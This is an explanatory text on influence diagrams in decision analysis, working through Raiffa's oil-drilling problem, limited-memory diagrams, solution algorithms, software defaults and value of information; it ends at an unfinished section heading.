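In the standard form of the diagram, a directed path must run through all the decision nodes, which puts them in a single order. The uncertain quantities fall into groups by when the decision maker observes them: before the first decision, between the first and the second, and so on, with a last group not observed until after the final decision. The order within a group does not matter.

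The standard form also assumes *no-forgetting*: at each decision, the decision maker remembers all earlier decisions and everything observed before them. If K(dᵢ) is what the decision maker knows at decision dᵢ, and Wᵢ is what they observe between the previous decision and this one, then

K(dᵢ) = K(dᵢ₋₁) ∪ {dᵢ₋₁} ∪ Wᵢ

Since the assumption implies the arrows from earlier information, builders usually leave them out to keep the drawing readable. The ban on cycles also prevents a decision maker from observing the consequences of a choice before making it. For example, treatment affects recovery, so an arrow from recovery back to the treatment decision would create a cycle.

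### Raiffa's oil-drilling problem

The standard teaching example comes from Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook on decision analysis. Harvard University's *The Oil Wildcatter* gives a version with full figures. A wildcatter, or independent oil prospector, has to decide whether to drill at a site before an option on it expires. The hole may be dry, wet or soaking. The profits below are net of the drilling cost of 70 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). Not drilling earns nothing.

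Before deciding, the wildcatter can pay 10 for a seismic test of the rock underneath. A closed structure is the most encouraging result, an open structure is less encouraging, and no structure is a bad sign. *The DTREE Procedure*, SAS's manual for a program that solves decision trees, also lists the probability of each result for each type of site.

| Site | Probability | Profit from drilling | P(no structure) | P(open structure) | P(closed structure) |
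|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | −70 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The influence diagram has six nodes:

- *Site*, a chance node: dry, wet or soaking.
- *Test?*, a decision node: test or don't test.
- *Test result*, a chance node: no structure, open structure, closed structure or "not available".
- *Drill?*, a decision node: drill or don't drill.
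- *Test cost*, a utility node: −10 with a test and 0 without.
- *Drilling profit*, a utility node: the profit in the table if the wildcatter drills and 0 otherwise.

Seven arrows connect the nodes. *Test result* has arrows from *Site* and *Test?*, because the result depends on the rock and exists only if the wildcatter pays for the test. Without a test, its state is "not available" with probability 1. *Drill?* has information arcs from *Test result* and *Test?*. The no-forgetting assumption would imply the arc from *Test?* even if it were not drawn. *Test cost* has an arrow from *Test?*, and *Drilling profit* has arrows from *Site* and *Drill?*.

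As in a Bayesian network, each missing arrow represents a claim about the problem. No arrow runs from *Test?* to *Site*, because a seismic test does not change how much oil there is. None runs from *Site* to *Drill?*, because the wildcatter cannot see the oil before drilling. No arrow points to *Test?*, so the wildcatter has only the prior probabilities when deciding whether to test.

Shachter describes a medical problem with much the same structure. A patient may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is usually fatal without treatment. The drug for it has serious side effects, and the test is a biopsy that removes brain tissue. The biopsy decision therefore affects the patient's quality of life directly, through complications, and indirectly, through what the doctors know when they decide whether to give the drug.

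### Strategies and their expected utility

A *policy* for a decision specifies which option to take for each state of the available information. A *strategy* is a set of policies, one for every decision. The wildcatter's strategy specifies whether to test and, for each of the four possible states of *Test result*, whether to drill. There are therefore 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies, although some differ only in what the wildcatter would do in situations that cannot arise under those strategies.

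Once the decision maker has settled on a strategy, the diagram turns back into a Bayesian network. Each decision node now behaves like a chance node whose table has a 1 for the option that the policy prescribes and a 0 for every other option. The probability of a complete combination x of states is again a product of tables:

P(x | strategy) = Π P(x_c | parents of c) × Π δ_d(x_d | parents of d)

where the first product runs over the chance nodes c, the second over the decision nodes d, and δ_d is the policy for d. The strategy's expected utility, as Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, write it, is the sum over all combinations of probability times total utility:

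EU(strategy) = Σₓ P(x | strategy) × Σᵤ Uᵤ(x)

where the inner sum adds up the utility nodes.

Take the cautious strategy of testing and then drilling only if the result is a closed structure. The wildcatter always pays 10 for the test. A closed structure occurs together with a dry site with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, with a wet site with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and with a soaking site with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. All other combinations bring no drilling profit, so

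EU = −10 + 0.05 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.10 × 200 = 11

Solving the diagram means finding the strategy for which this sum is largest.

### When utilities can be added

Splitting the total utility into several nodes keeps each function small, but it requires an assumption about preferences. In the oil problem, that assumption holds if the wildcatter cares only about average profit, so that losing 10 is equally bad whatever else happens.

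The Harvard case study also describes a risk-averse wildcatter with only 100 in capital, whose utilities are measured on a scale where having nothing is 0 and having 400 is 1. The wildcatter would be barely willing to take an even chance of losing all the capital or gaining 300, so having 100 has a utility of 0.5. The wildcatter would also swap an even chance of winning 300 or nothing for a certain gain of 100, which gives having 200 a utility of 0.75, and would pay 60 to remove an even chance of losing everything, which gives having 40 a utility of 0.25.

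If straight lines join those points, paying 10 for the test lowers utility by 0.0625 when the wildcatter has drilled a dry hole and is down to 30, but by only 0.0125 when the site was soaking and the wildcatter has 300. A separate *Test cost* node can hold only one number for the price of a test, so the two utility nodes have to be merged into one whose parents are *Test?*, *Drill?* and *Site*.

Some utilities should be multiplied rather than added, as when each year of life is weighted by its quality. Jensen and Nielsen suggest taking logarithms to turn the product into a sum, but this can change the recommendation. An even gamble between utilities of 1 and 100 has an expected utility of 50.5, which beats a certain 20. With natural logarithms, the gamble averages about 2.3 and the certain option is worth 3.0, so the certain option becomes the better choice. A *super-value node*, which Jensen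 and Nielsen also mention, is safer. It is a utility node that combines the values of other utility nodes using whatever formula fits the preferences.

### Comparison with a decision tree

The older way to set out such a problem is a *decision tree*, which shows every possible course of events as a separate path. The tree for the oil problem has 16 paths. Without a test, the wildcatter either drills, with three possible outcomes, or walks away, which makes four paths. With a test, the same four paths follow each of the three possible results, which makes 12 more.

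A tree with sixteen paths is manageable, and many people find trees easier to follow because they show events in order, but that order is inconvenient for the person who supplies the probabilities. The wildcatter sees the test result before the oil, so the tree needs the probability of a closed structure (0.24) and the probability of a soaking site given a closed structure (0.10 / 0.24, or about 0.42). A geologist is more likely to know how often soaking sites show a closed structure. Someone therefore has to apply Bayes's rule before drawing the tree, whereas the influence diagram uses the geologist's figures directly.

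Another yes/no uncertainty can double the number of paths in a decision tree, but it adds only one node to an influence diagram. The diagram stays small because its tables and functions hold the detail, though the computation may not stay small.

### When the decision maker forgets

No-forgetting is a realistic assumption for a wildcatter who makes two decisions within a few weeks, but less so for the pig breeder in an example by Lauritzen and Nilsson. Each pig grows for four months, after which a healthy one sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a diseased one for 300. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for the disease and may inject it with a drug. Each injection costs 100 kroner. The test detects 80 percent of sick pigs and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. One pig in ten is sick at the start. From one month to the next, the drug lowers a healthy pig's risk of falling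 ill from 0.2 to 0.1 and a sick pig's chance of staying ill from 0.9 to 0.5.

The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs and knows only a pig's age and its latest test result. A standard influence diagram would assume that the breeder remembers all of a pig's earlier tests and injections, so by the third month the policy would need an instruction for each of 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. A *limited-memory influence diagram* drops this no-forgetting assumption, so each decision maker knows exactly what the information arcs show. The third month's policy then needs only two instructions, one for a positive test and one for a negative.

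In this case, forgetting costs the breeder only about 2 kroner per pig, so keeping records may not cover the cost of the paperwork. The best strategy with full records earns an expected 729 kroner per pig. The best strategy without records is to inject nothing in the first month and then inject whenever the latest test is positive, which earns 727. Injecting after every positive test, including in the first month, earns 718, and never injecting earns 669. These figures are invented, however, and memory could matter far more for a disease that a single test seldom detects.

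Limited-memory diagrams also suit teams whose members share a goal but cannot pass on everything they have seen. They drop the requirement that decisions follow a single order, so two people can decide in parallel.

Some modelers assume that the decision maker remembers only part of the past, even when they forget nothing, to make the problem smaller. In an example diagram from Jensen and Nielsen, the decision maker knows eleven earlier quantities by the fourth decision. If each has ten states, the policy for that decision has to cover 10¹¹ situations. Assuming that the decision maker remembers only one decision back reduces the eleven quantities to five and the situations to 100,000. The resulting strategy is an approximation, but the decision maker can improve it by solving a new diagram at each decision with everything they actually know.

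The two conventions can cause confusion because a builder may leave an arrow out of a standard diagram as obvious, while the same omission in a limited-memory diagram means that the decision maker lacks that information. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) use "influence diagram" for both kinds. They also note that GeNIe, a widely available solver, assumes no-forgetting, while Hugin, another solver, defaults to a method that Lauritzen and Nilsson designed for limited memory. The convention does not matter in the oil problem, because a wildcatter who forgot whether there had been a test could tell from the result, which is "not available" only when there was none.

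### When one choice removes another

The "not available" state works around a general limitation of influence diagrams, which have the same nodes in every scenario. In many real problems, an early choice or observation determines which later ones exist. Decision analysts call such problems *asymmetric*.

Bielza and colleagues illustrate this with an electricity company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none. It can first test the advanced reactor's components for $1 billion. If the results are bad, the company cannot build the advanced reactor because the regulator will not license it. If the company builds a conventional reactor, there is no advanced reactor that could have an accident. If it skips the test, it has no results to observe before building.

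A decision tree leaves out the branches that cannot occur and has 21 scenarios. The influence diagram must keep every node in every scenario and needs an extra "no result" state, which brings the total to 144. To represent the licensing rule, the builder penalizes building an advanced reactor after bad results so heavily that no optimal strategy includes it. This produces the right recommendation, but a reader could mistake the penalty for a real cost.

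The patch adds little to the diagram when there is one optional test, but it becomes unwieldy when a doctor can choose among several tests and do them in any order. For two tests, the diagram needs a first and a second test decision, each with three options (test A, test B or neither), and each result node needs five states: positive or negative for either test, or no test. In the same way, twenty tests would need twenty decisions with 21 options each and twenty result nodes with 41 states each. Jensen and Nielsen call the representation "quite inhuman" beyond two tests. This is a serious limitation for decision support because diagnosing patients and troubleshooting machines largely consist of choosing which test to do next.

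Researchers have extended influence diagrams in several ways. In 1993 Smith, Holtzman and Matheson kept the graph but replaced the tables with small trees that list only the possible combinations. Covaliu and Oliver's *sequential decision diagram* adds a second graph, in which the arrows show what happens next and carry conditions such as "if there was no test". The builder still needs an ordinary influence diagram for the probabilities. Jensen and Vomlelová's *unconstrained influence diagram* (2002) gives each test its own yes/no decision and leaves the order of the tests open. Its solution therefore has to specify which decision to consider next as well as which option to take.

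*Sequential influence diagrams* combine these ideas, and Bielza and colleagues judge them very efficient at representing tests that can come in any order. Even with a compact diagram, though, an exact solution may be infeasible when there are many tests. Some rules are awkward to express in any of these notations, such as a limit of two doses of a risky treatment with a control treatment before and after each. Bielza and colleagues found few studies that compare the notations.

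### From the Persian Gulf to artificial intelligence

Influence diagrams originated in 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group wanted to measure the value of the agency's information and determine whether the agency should put more resources into collecting it. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. The group first used influence diagrams to produce smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities, and then found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers communicate.

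Bielza and colleagues credit Allen Miller with the drawing convention for influence diagrams and Ronald Howard with the name. The first paper was classified. A public report for the Pentagon's research agency followed in 1976, and in 1981 Howard and James Matheson wrote the paper that decision analysts now treat as the founding one. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that analysts previously had to use a decision tree and a separate "nature's tree" of the uncertainties, and that one diagram replaced both. Their 1981 paper was hard to find for years. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, it came out as a technical report and then in a 1984 collection, but no journal printed it until *Decision Analysis* did in 2005.

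By then the Bayesian network had become much better known than the influence diagram. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the network, explains why in a retrospective essay, *Influence Diagrams*. Graphs are useful for automated reasoning because they let a builder specify probabilities in separate pieces, construct a model systematically, read off independencies and compute answers efficiently. Pearl argues that the original influence diagram had no formal theory of any of these tasks, whereas researchers defined the Bayesian network directly in terms of them. According to Bielza and colleagues' summary of the essay, artificial-intelligence researchers of the early 1980s also had little contact with decision analysts and built their own tools. Economists and social scientists kept to older path diagrams, whose numbers came from data instead of expert judgement.

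Pearl was not a neutral observer, and others give the influence diagram more credit. Shachter credits the 1976 report and Howard and Matheson's paper with the first full descriptions of how a directed graph factorises a joint distribution, and the computer scientist Craig Boutilier calls the diagram's impact on artificial intelligence profound. The two views are compatible, since the SRI group could have had the idea without the theorems and algorithms that made it useful to programmers. Bayesian networks are also more widely used because a program that only diagnoses or predicts doesn't need decisions or utilities. Medical analysts do need to model decisions, but Pauker and Wong found that influence diagrams had spread slowly in medicine because most analysts kept using decision trees.

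## How is the best strategy computed?

The wildcatter in the oil-drilling problem has only 32 strategies, so a program could compute the expected utility of each one and pick the largest. This is infeasible for larger problems. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) gives the example of a single decision with ten options, made after observing four quantities with three possible values each. The decision maker can face 3⁴ = 81 situations, with ten options in each, so there are 10⁸¹ policies. But the best option in one situation does not depend on what the decision maker would do in another, so a program can choose the best option for each situation separately, which takes only 81 × 10 = 810 evaluations. Most solution methods extend this idea to several decisions.

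### Working backwards

The program solves the last decision first, because its consequences do not depend on any later choice. For each combination of facts the decision maker might know at that point, the program averages each option's utility over everything still unknown and keeps the option with the highest average. It can then treat the last decision as a chance node with a known table and solve the decision before it in the same way.

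As before, Wᵢ is what the decision maker observes between the previous decision and dᵢ. If Wₙ₊₁ is whatever they have not observed by the last decision dₙ, the highest achievable expected utility is

Σ(W₁) max(d₁) Σ(W₂) max(d₂) … Σ(Wₙ) max(dₙ) Σ(Wₙ₊₁) [P × U]

where P is the product of the chance nodes' tables, U is the total utility, and the program carries out the operations from right to left. In the oil problem this becomes

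max(Test?) Σ(Test result) max(Drill?) Σ(Site) [P × U]

Suppose the wildcatter has paid for the test. For each result, the program sums over the three types of site, multiplying the site's probability, the probability of that result at such a site and the profit from drilling there (in thousands of dollars):

- *No structure:* 0.5 × 0.6 × (−70) + 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = −12.5
- *Open structure:* 0.5 × 0.3 × (−70) + 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 200 = 11.5
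- *Closed structure:* 0.5 × 0.1 × (−70) + 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 21

Not drilling is worth 0 whatever the test shows, so the wildcatter should not drill after "no structure" but should drill after either of the other results. The expected value with the test is 0 + 11.5 + 21 = 32.5, or 22.5 after the test cost of 10. Without a test, drilling is worth 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20. The best strategy is therefore to test and then drill unless the test shows no structure, although this is worth only 2.5 more than drilling without a test.

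Each of the three drilling values is already multiplied by the probability of its result. For a closed structure, the value is 21 and the probability is 0.24, so the wildcatter's expected profit after seeing that result is 21 / 0.24 = 87.5. Dividing by the probability doesn't change the value's sign, so the program can choose between drilling and walking away without applying Bayes's rule.

### Removing nodes from the diagram

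Many analysts still solve an influence diagram by converting it into a decision tree, as Bielza and colleagues note. In 1986 Ross Shachter published the first algorithm that works on the diagram itself. It removes one node at a time until only a single utility node is left, holding the maximum expected utility. Shachter describes these operations:

- *Removing a barren node.* The program deletes any chance or decision node without children, because it cannot affect the utility.
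- *Removing a chance node.* If the node's only child is a utility node, the program averages the utility over the chance node's states.
- *Removing a decision node.* If the node's only child is a utility node, and the decision maker will know all of that utility node's other parents, the program records the best option for each combination of their states and keeps its utility.
- *Reversing an arrow.* The program uses Bayes's rule to turn round an arrow between two chance nodes, and each node inherits the other's parents. This is allowed only if no other directed path runs from the first node to the second, since the reversal would then create a cycle.
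- *Merging utility nodes.* The program replaces two utility nodes with their sum.

In the oil problem, the program cannot remove *Drill?* first, because the profit also depends on *Site*, which the wildcatter has not seen. It cannot yet remove *Site* either, because *Site* has an arrow to *Test result*. It therefore reverses that arrow, which gives the probability of each type of site after each result, and then removes *Site* by averaging over it. If the wildcatter has tested, drilling is worth −30.5 after no structure, 32.9 after an open structure and 87.5 after a closed one.

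Removing *Drill?* replaces the −30.5 with 0. The program then removes *Test result* by averaging over the three results, whose probabilities are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, and again gets 32.5 with a test and 20 without. Merging the two utility nodes subtracts the cost of the test, and removing *Test?* leaves 22.5.

The weakness of this method is that reversing an arrow can add more arrows, so an expert's compact diagram can grow as the program solves it.

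### Using a Bayesian-network program

Software that only computes probabilities can also solve an influence diagram, provided that someone first converts the utilities into probabilities. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a 1988 paper put online in 2013, turns each decision node into a chance node and the utility node into a yes/no chance node V, with

P(V = yes | parents) = (utility − worst utility) / (best utility − worst utility)

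Total utility in the oil problem ranges from −80, for testing and then drilling a dry hole, to 200, for drilling a soaking site without a test. Utilities can be converted to probabilities by rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1. Testing and then drilling a soaking site has a utility of 190, which converts to a probability of 270 / 280, or about 0.96. The proof of the expected-utility theorem uses the same technique.

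To find out whether to drill when the test shows a closed structure, the program enters the test and its result as evidence, sets *Drill?* to each option in turn and computes the probability of V. The probability is 0.5625 for drilling and 0.25 for not drilling, so the wildcatter should drill. Converting 0.5625 back to a profit gives 280 × 0.5625 − 80 = 77.5, which is the expected profit of 87.5 from drilling less the 10 spent on the test.

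With several decisions, the program has to repeat such queries for every combination of later observations and choices. In effect, it builds and solves a decision tree as it runs. In a 1992 paper, *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, Shachter and Peot (2013) reduce the number of queries by giving a decision's options equal probabilities, entering "V = yes" as if someone had observed it, and computing the joint probability of the options and the states of information. Because the options start out equally probable, Bayes's rule makes their posterior probabilities proportional to their rescaled expected utilities, so the most probable option in each state is the best one. After a closed structure, for example, drilling has a probability of 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.25), or about 0.69. The program then fixes this policy and moves to the preceding decision.

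Cooper's conversion also allows approximate answers, which matter because exact inference is NP-hard. Some approximate algorithms compute a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrow the gap as they run. The program can stop once one option's lower bound is above every other option's upper bound, even if the exact utilities are still unclear. Random simulation is another possibility, but Cooper warns that it converges slowly when the evidence is improbable or there is a lot of it.

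### Why the order of operations matters

A program can sum out the variables of a Bayesian network in whatever order keeps the tables small, but in an influence diagram, changing the order of a sum and a maximisation can change the answer. For example, if the wildcatter has already paid for the test and we ignore its cost, the correct order gives an expected payoff of 32.5. If the program summed over the test results before maximising over whether to drill, it would make one choice for all three results and get 20, the same as without the test. If it maximised before summing over the types of site, it would get 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55, which a wildcatter could expect only by knowing the type of site before deciding.

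The program can still choose the order within each group of variables that the decision maker observes together, but it has to process the groups one at a time, which can force it to build large tables. Many programs use a *junction tree*, which arranges the variables in overlapping clusters, and pass summary tables between the clusters. Each cluster's table has an entry for every combination of its variables' states, so the time and memory needed depend mostly on the largest cluster. In 1994 Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer adapted junction trees to influence diagrams by making the clusters follow the order of decisions, which tends to make them larger.

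In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, a paper from 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) show how to avoid some of this computation. In their example with four decisions, the largest cluster has six variables in the older kind of tree and four in theirs. If every variable had ten states, the largest table would shrink from a million entries to 10,000.

Part of the saving comes from deleting information that a decision maker has but does not need. The program can delete an information arc if the variable it comes from is independent of every utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the decision maker knows. Mauá and colleagues describe a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, with the aim of leaving it empty. A player who knows how many balls are in the urn does not need to know the previous player's move. Since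 this criterion uses only the graph, it can miss information that is redundant because of the particular probabilities or utilities. In the oil problem it keeps the arc from *Test?* to *Drill?*, although the test result makes that arc redundant.

The rest of the reduction in computation comes from handling one decision at a time. The program gives the earlier decisions arbitrary policies and the later ones the policies it has already found, which turns all these decisions into chance nodes. Only one maximisation remains, at the end, so the program can do all the sums in the most convenient order. Under no-forgetting, the arbitrary policies don't affect the result, because the decision maker will know what they did earlier, whatever their reasons.

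Even so, much of what the decision maker remembers may be relevant. Nilsson and Höhle (2005), in *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, describe a robot that has ten moves to reach a goal in a maze. Before each move, its four wall sensors together give one of 16 readings, so by the tenth move it could have received any of more than a trillion (16¹⁰) sequences of readings. No algorithm can quickly write out an instruction for each sequence that could occur, so Nilsson and Höhle let the robot use only its current reading.

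### Improving one policy at a time

Working backwards can fail in a limited-memory influence diagram. Without records, the pig breeder cannot tell whether an animal with a positive test has already had an injection. The chance that the animal is sick, and so whether to inject it now, may depend on the breeder's policy for earlier months. But that policy should take account of what the breeder will do later, so there may be no decision that can be settled first.

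Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore proposed *single policy updating*, which improves a complete strategy step by step. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) sets out the cycle:

1. Remove the current policy for one decision, leaving the others as they are.
2. Compute the policy for that decision that gives the highest expected utility in combination with the others.
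3. Put the new policy into the strategy and move to another decision.

The program stops when no change to a single policy would raise expected utility. Expected utility never falls during the process, and the number of strategies is finite, so the program always stops. It is certain to end at the best strategy if one decision has a policy that is best whatever the other policies are, and if, once that policy is fixed, another decision has a policy that is best whatever the remaining policies are, and so on. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that every diagram with no-forgetting has this property. In such a diagram, the program needs to update each policy only once if it starts from the last decision.

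In other diagrams, the program can stop before it finds the best strategy. In an example from Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), the journal version of the 2011 paper, a fire dispatcher decides separately whether to send each of three units. Each unit costs 1, and the operation succeeds, which is worth 3.5, only if all three go. Sending all three is worth 0.5, sending nobody 0 and sending two −2. If the program starts from "send nobody", adding one unit costs 1 and achieves nothing, so it stops there.

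The usual starting point, which gives each option equal probability, does not help. The first unit would succeed only if both of the others also went, which has probability 1/4, so sending it has an expected benefit of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875, less than its cost of 1. The program therefore leaves it behind, and sending the others would then achieve nothing.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose success needs ten units and is worth 500. Sending all ten would gain 490 after costs, but the first unit's choice is evaluated with only a 1 in 512 chance that the other nine will go. Its expected contribution is 500 / 512, or about 0.98, which is still below its cost of 1, so again no unit goes.

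A program can restart from several different strategies, or it can use simulated annealing, one of the alternatives Nilsson and Höhle propose. This method occasionally accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum. Both approaches make a good result more likely, but the user still can't tell whether a better strategy exists.

### Finding the true optimum with limited memory

Mauá and colleagues (2012) use an exact method that eliminates variables one at a time, as in Bayesian network inference, but keeps several candidate policies instead of committing to one. It discards a candidate only when another is at least as good in every circumstance that could still matter.

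The pig breeder's last decision illustrates this. In the third month, the breeder can inject never, always, only after a positive test or only after a negative one. The earlier figures for the disease, the drug and the market give these expected returns, in kroner, depending on the pig's true health in that month:

| Policy in the third month | Healthy pig | Sick pig |
|---|---|---|
| Never inject | 860 | 370 |
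| Always inject | 830 | 550 |
| Inject if positive | 857 | 514 |
| Inject if negative | 833 | 406 |

"Inject if negative" does worse than "inject if positive" for both healthy and sick pigs, so its average is lower however likely the pig is to be sick, and the program can drop it. The program has to keep the other three policies because the best of them depends on how many pigs are sick by the third month, which depends on the earlier decisions. It then combines these three with the four policies for the second month and prunes again.

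On randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies, this method was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier exact method from 2008. Its performance depends on how many candidates it can drop. In the worst case it drops none, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Mauá and colleagues prove that solving a limited-memory diagram is NP-hard even if the graph has no loops and a treewidth of two, and no variable has more than three states. Probabilities are easy to compute in a Bayesian network that simple. The difficulty comes from coordinating decisions made without full information about each other. Solving the diagram is at least as hard as the *partition problem*, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals.

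If variables can have any number of states, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a strategy close to the best one unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the number of states and the treewidth both stay below fixed limits, an algorithm from the 2011 paper can get as close to the optimum as the user likes in a reasonable time, though closer approximations take longer.

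### Turning the diagram into a linear programme

Another exact approach is to translate the diagram into a *mixed-integer linear programme*, in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all linear and some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then be used. Solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which gives an upper limit on the maximum, and then search for a solution that meets the requirement and that they can prove is best. The closer this limit is to the true maximum, the less they have to search.

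*Decision Programming*, which Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira published in 2022, uses two sets of variables. For each option in each state of information, one variable is 1 if the strategy includes that option and 0 if not. For each complete path of events and choices, another variable is 1 if the strategy allows that path. The solver maximises the sum of probability times utility over the allowed paths. The constraints require exactly one option in each state of information and rule out any path containing a choice that is not in the strategy. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so the programme can quickly become too large to solve.

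*Rooted junction trees*, which Parmentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, base the variables on the clusters of a junction tree instead of on complete paths. The programme's size depends on the treewidth and can stay manageable even for a long diagram. The method suits problems where much the same decision recurs, such as the pig breeder's, but not diagrams with large clusters.

In January 2026 Terho and colleagues published a more compact version of Decision Programming. Paths that look the same to the decision maker can share one variable, because they must all be allowed or all be ruled out. The wildcatter never sees the site before drilling, so the three paths with "test, closed structure, drill" share a variable. Its coefficient is the drilling value of 21 less the expected test cost of 0.24 × 10, or 18.6. The 24 paths in the oil problem therefore need only 8 variables. Terho and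 colleagues also added a constraint that brings the solver's first upper limit closer to the true answer.

They compared the three formulations on 50 random versions of each problem, with a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. One problem concerns the inspection and maintenance of a turbine, whose condition and other uncertain quantities are continuous and have to be divided into a few states. Another is an oil problem in which the wildcatter chooses among several tests. The third concerns the water quality of a Finnish lake, and there the aim was to maximise the average of the worst 20 percent of outcomes instead of expected utility. These are the average times with the solver's default settings:

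| Problem | Terho and colleagues | Rooted junction tree | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 states | 2.6 s | 42 s | none solved |
| Turbine, 4 states | 49 s | 758 s (10 of 50 solved) | none solved |
| Turbine, 6 states | 1,111 s | none solved | none solved |
| Oil, 5 tests | 2.1 s | 48 s | 272 s |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
| Oil, 7 tests | 107 s | none solved | none solved |
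| Lake, 9 states | 1.1 s | 3,080 s (37 of 50 solved) | none solved |

Much of the difference in the turbine problem comes from the number of variables. With six states, the new formulation had about 70,000, compared with about a million for the rooted junction tree and 90 million for the original Decision Programming. The gain in speed can also improve the advice, because it lets the analyst use more states and so approximate a continuous quantity more closely. The new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities, and it ran out of memory on the oil problem with eight tests.

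Rooted junction trees remain better for some problems. In the oil problem above, the wildcatter chooses all the tests at the start. If the wildcatter can instead see each result before choosing the next test, the number of variables for the testing decisions grows exponentially. The rooted junction tree is then more efficient because its first upper limit is closer to the answer. Terho and colleagues also recommend it for periodic problems such as the pig breeder's. They conclude that no formulation is best for every problem and that analysts need more guidance on which to choose.

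The experiments compare linear programmes only with one another, and working backwards can be much faster when it applies. In the oil problem with seven tests, each test has four possibilities (not run, or one of three results), which makes 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Working backwards compares drilling with walking away once for each combination, which any computer can do quickly, whereas the new formulation took 107 seconds. A linear programme is more useful when the decision maker has limited memory, or when the strategy must satisfy a condition that links separate branches, such as a cap on the overall probability of an accident. Whether an option is acceptable in one branch then depends on the risks taken in others, so the branches cannot be settled separately.

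### What widely used software does

The person who builds the diagram often doesn't see which algorithm solves it. According to Terho and colleagues, GeNIe's default algorithm uses Cooper's method to work through all the feasible strategies. GeNIe assumes no-forgetting, so it does not guarantee the best strategy for a decision maker who forgets. For example, its advice to the pig breeder could depend on test results that the breeder never wrote down.

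Hugin uses single policy updating by default, so it considers only strategies that the decision maker can follow with the information shown. If the arcs include everything the decision maker remembers, working backwards through the decisions gives the best strategy. If they do not, Hugin may stop at a local optimum, as in the fire dispatcher's problem. An analyst who needs a guarantee of the best strategy for a forgetful decision maker has to use an exact method, such as the one by Mauá and colleagues or a mixed-integer programme.

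## When is it worth paying for more information before deciding?

The wildcatter in the oil-drilling problem should buy the seismic test for 10 thousand dollars, but the expected gain over drilling without it is only 2.5 thousand. At 15 thousand, buying the same test would be a mistake. Decision analysts judge whether a test, a survey or a second opinion is worth its price by calculating its *value of information*, which is the gain in expected utility from learning something before deciding, without subtracting the cost of learning it.

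### What a test is worth

Dittmer and Jensen (2013), in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, write the value of observing E before making decision d as

VOI(E) = Σₑ P(e) × max(d) EU(d | e) − max(d) EU(d)

The first term takes the expected utility of the best option for each possible result e and averages over the results. The second is the expected utility of the best option without the information. In the oil problem (in thousands of dollars), these are 32.5 and 20, so the test is worth 12.5, more than its price of 10. All of that value comes from the result "no structure", which has probability 0.41. Drilling after this result would lose 30.5 on average, so the wildcatter doesn't drill, which adds 0.41 × 30.5 ≈ 12.5 to the expected utility. After an open or a closed structure, the wildcatter drills, which is also the best choice without a test.

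*Perfect information* means learning the uncertain quantity itself. A wildcatter who knew the type of site would drill only if it was wet or soaking and could expect 55, so perfect information about the site is worth 55 − 20 = 35. Adding an information arc from *Site* to *Drill?* in the influence diagram would raise the expected value by this amount. Shachter notes that this value is an upper bound for any information about the same quantity, so the wildcatter can turn down a test that costs 40, however accurate it is. Flexibility can sometimes replace information. Instead of paying for a weather forecast, Shachter's holidaymaker could book a resort with many activities and choose each morning.

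In a larger example, an electricity company can pay $1 billion to test the components of an advanced reactor. In Bielza and colleagues' solution, the company's best choice without the test is a conventional reactor, with an expected profit of $7.76 billion. If the test results are excellent (probability 0.6), an advanced reactor becomes the better choice, with an expected profit of $10.04 billion. The test is therefore worth 0.6 × (10.04 − 7.76), or about $1.37 billion, which is more than its price, so the company should buy it.

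In an example from Dittmer and Jensen, a farmer deciding whether to spray in April cannot first observe May's fungus attack, and can only ask what would happen under each option. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013) shows that the value of knowing this depends on how the options' outcomes are related. A space mission can go to Mars or Venus, and either landing succeeds with probability 0.6. On Mars, success is worth 50 and failure 10. On Venus, success is worth 100 and failure −10. Without further information, Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56. If the two landings would always succeed or fail together, perfect information is worth 8. With Ezawa's probabilities, under which the outcomes match about 91 percent of the time, it is worth 9.84. If the outcomes were independent, it would be worth 17.6, because Mars would more often succeed when Venus failed.

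### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker

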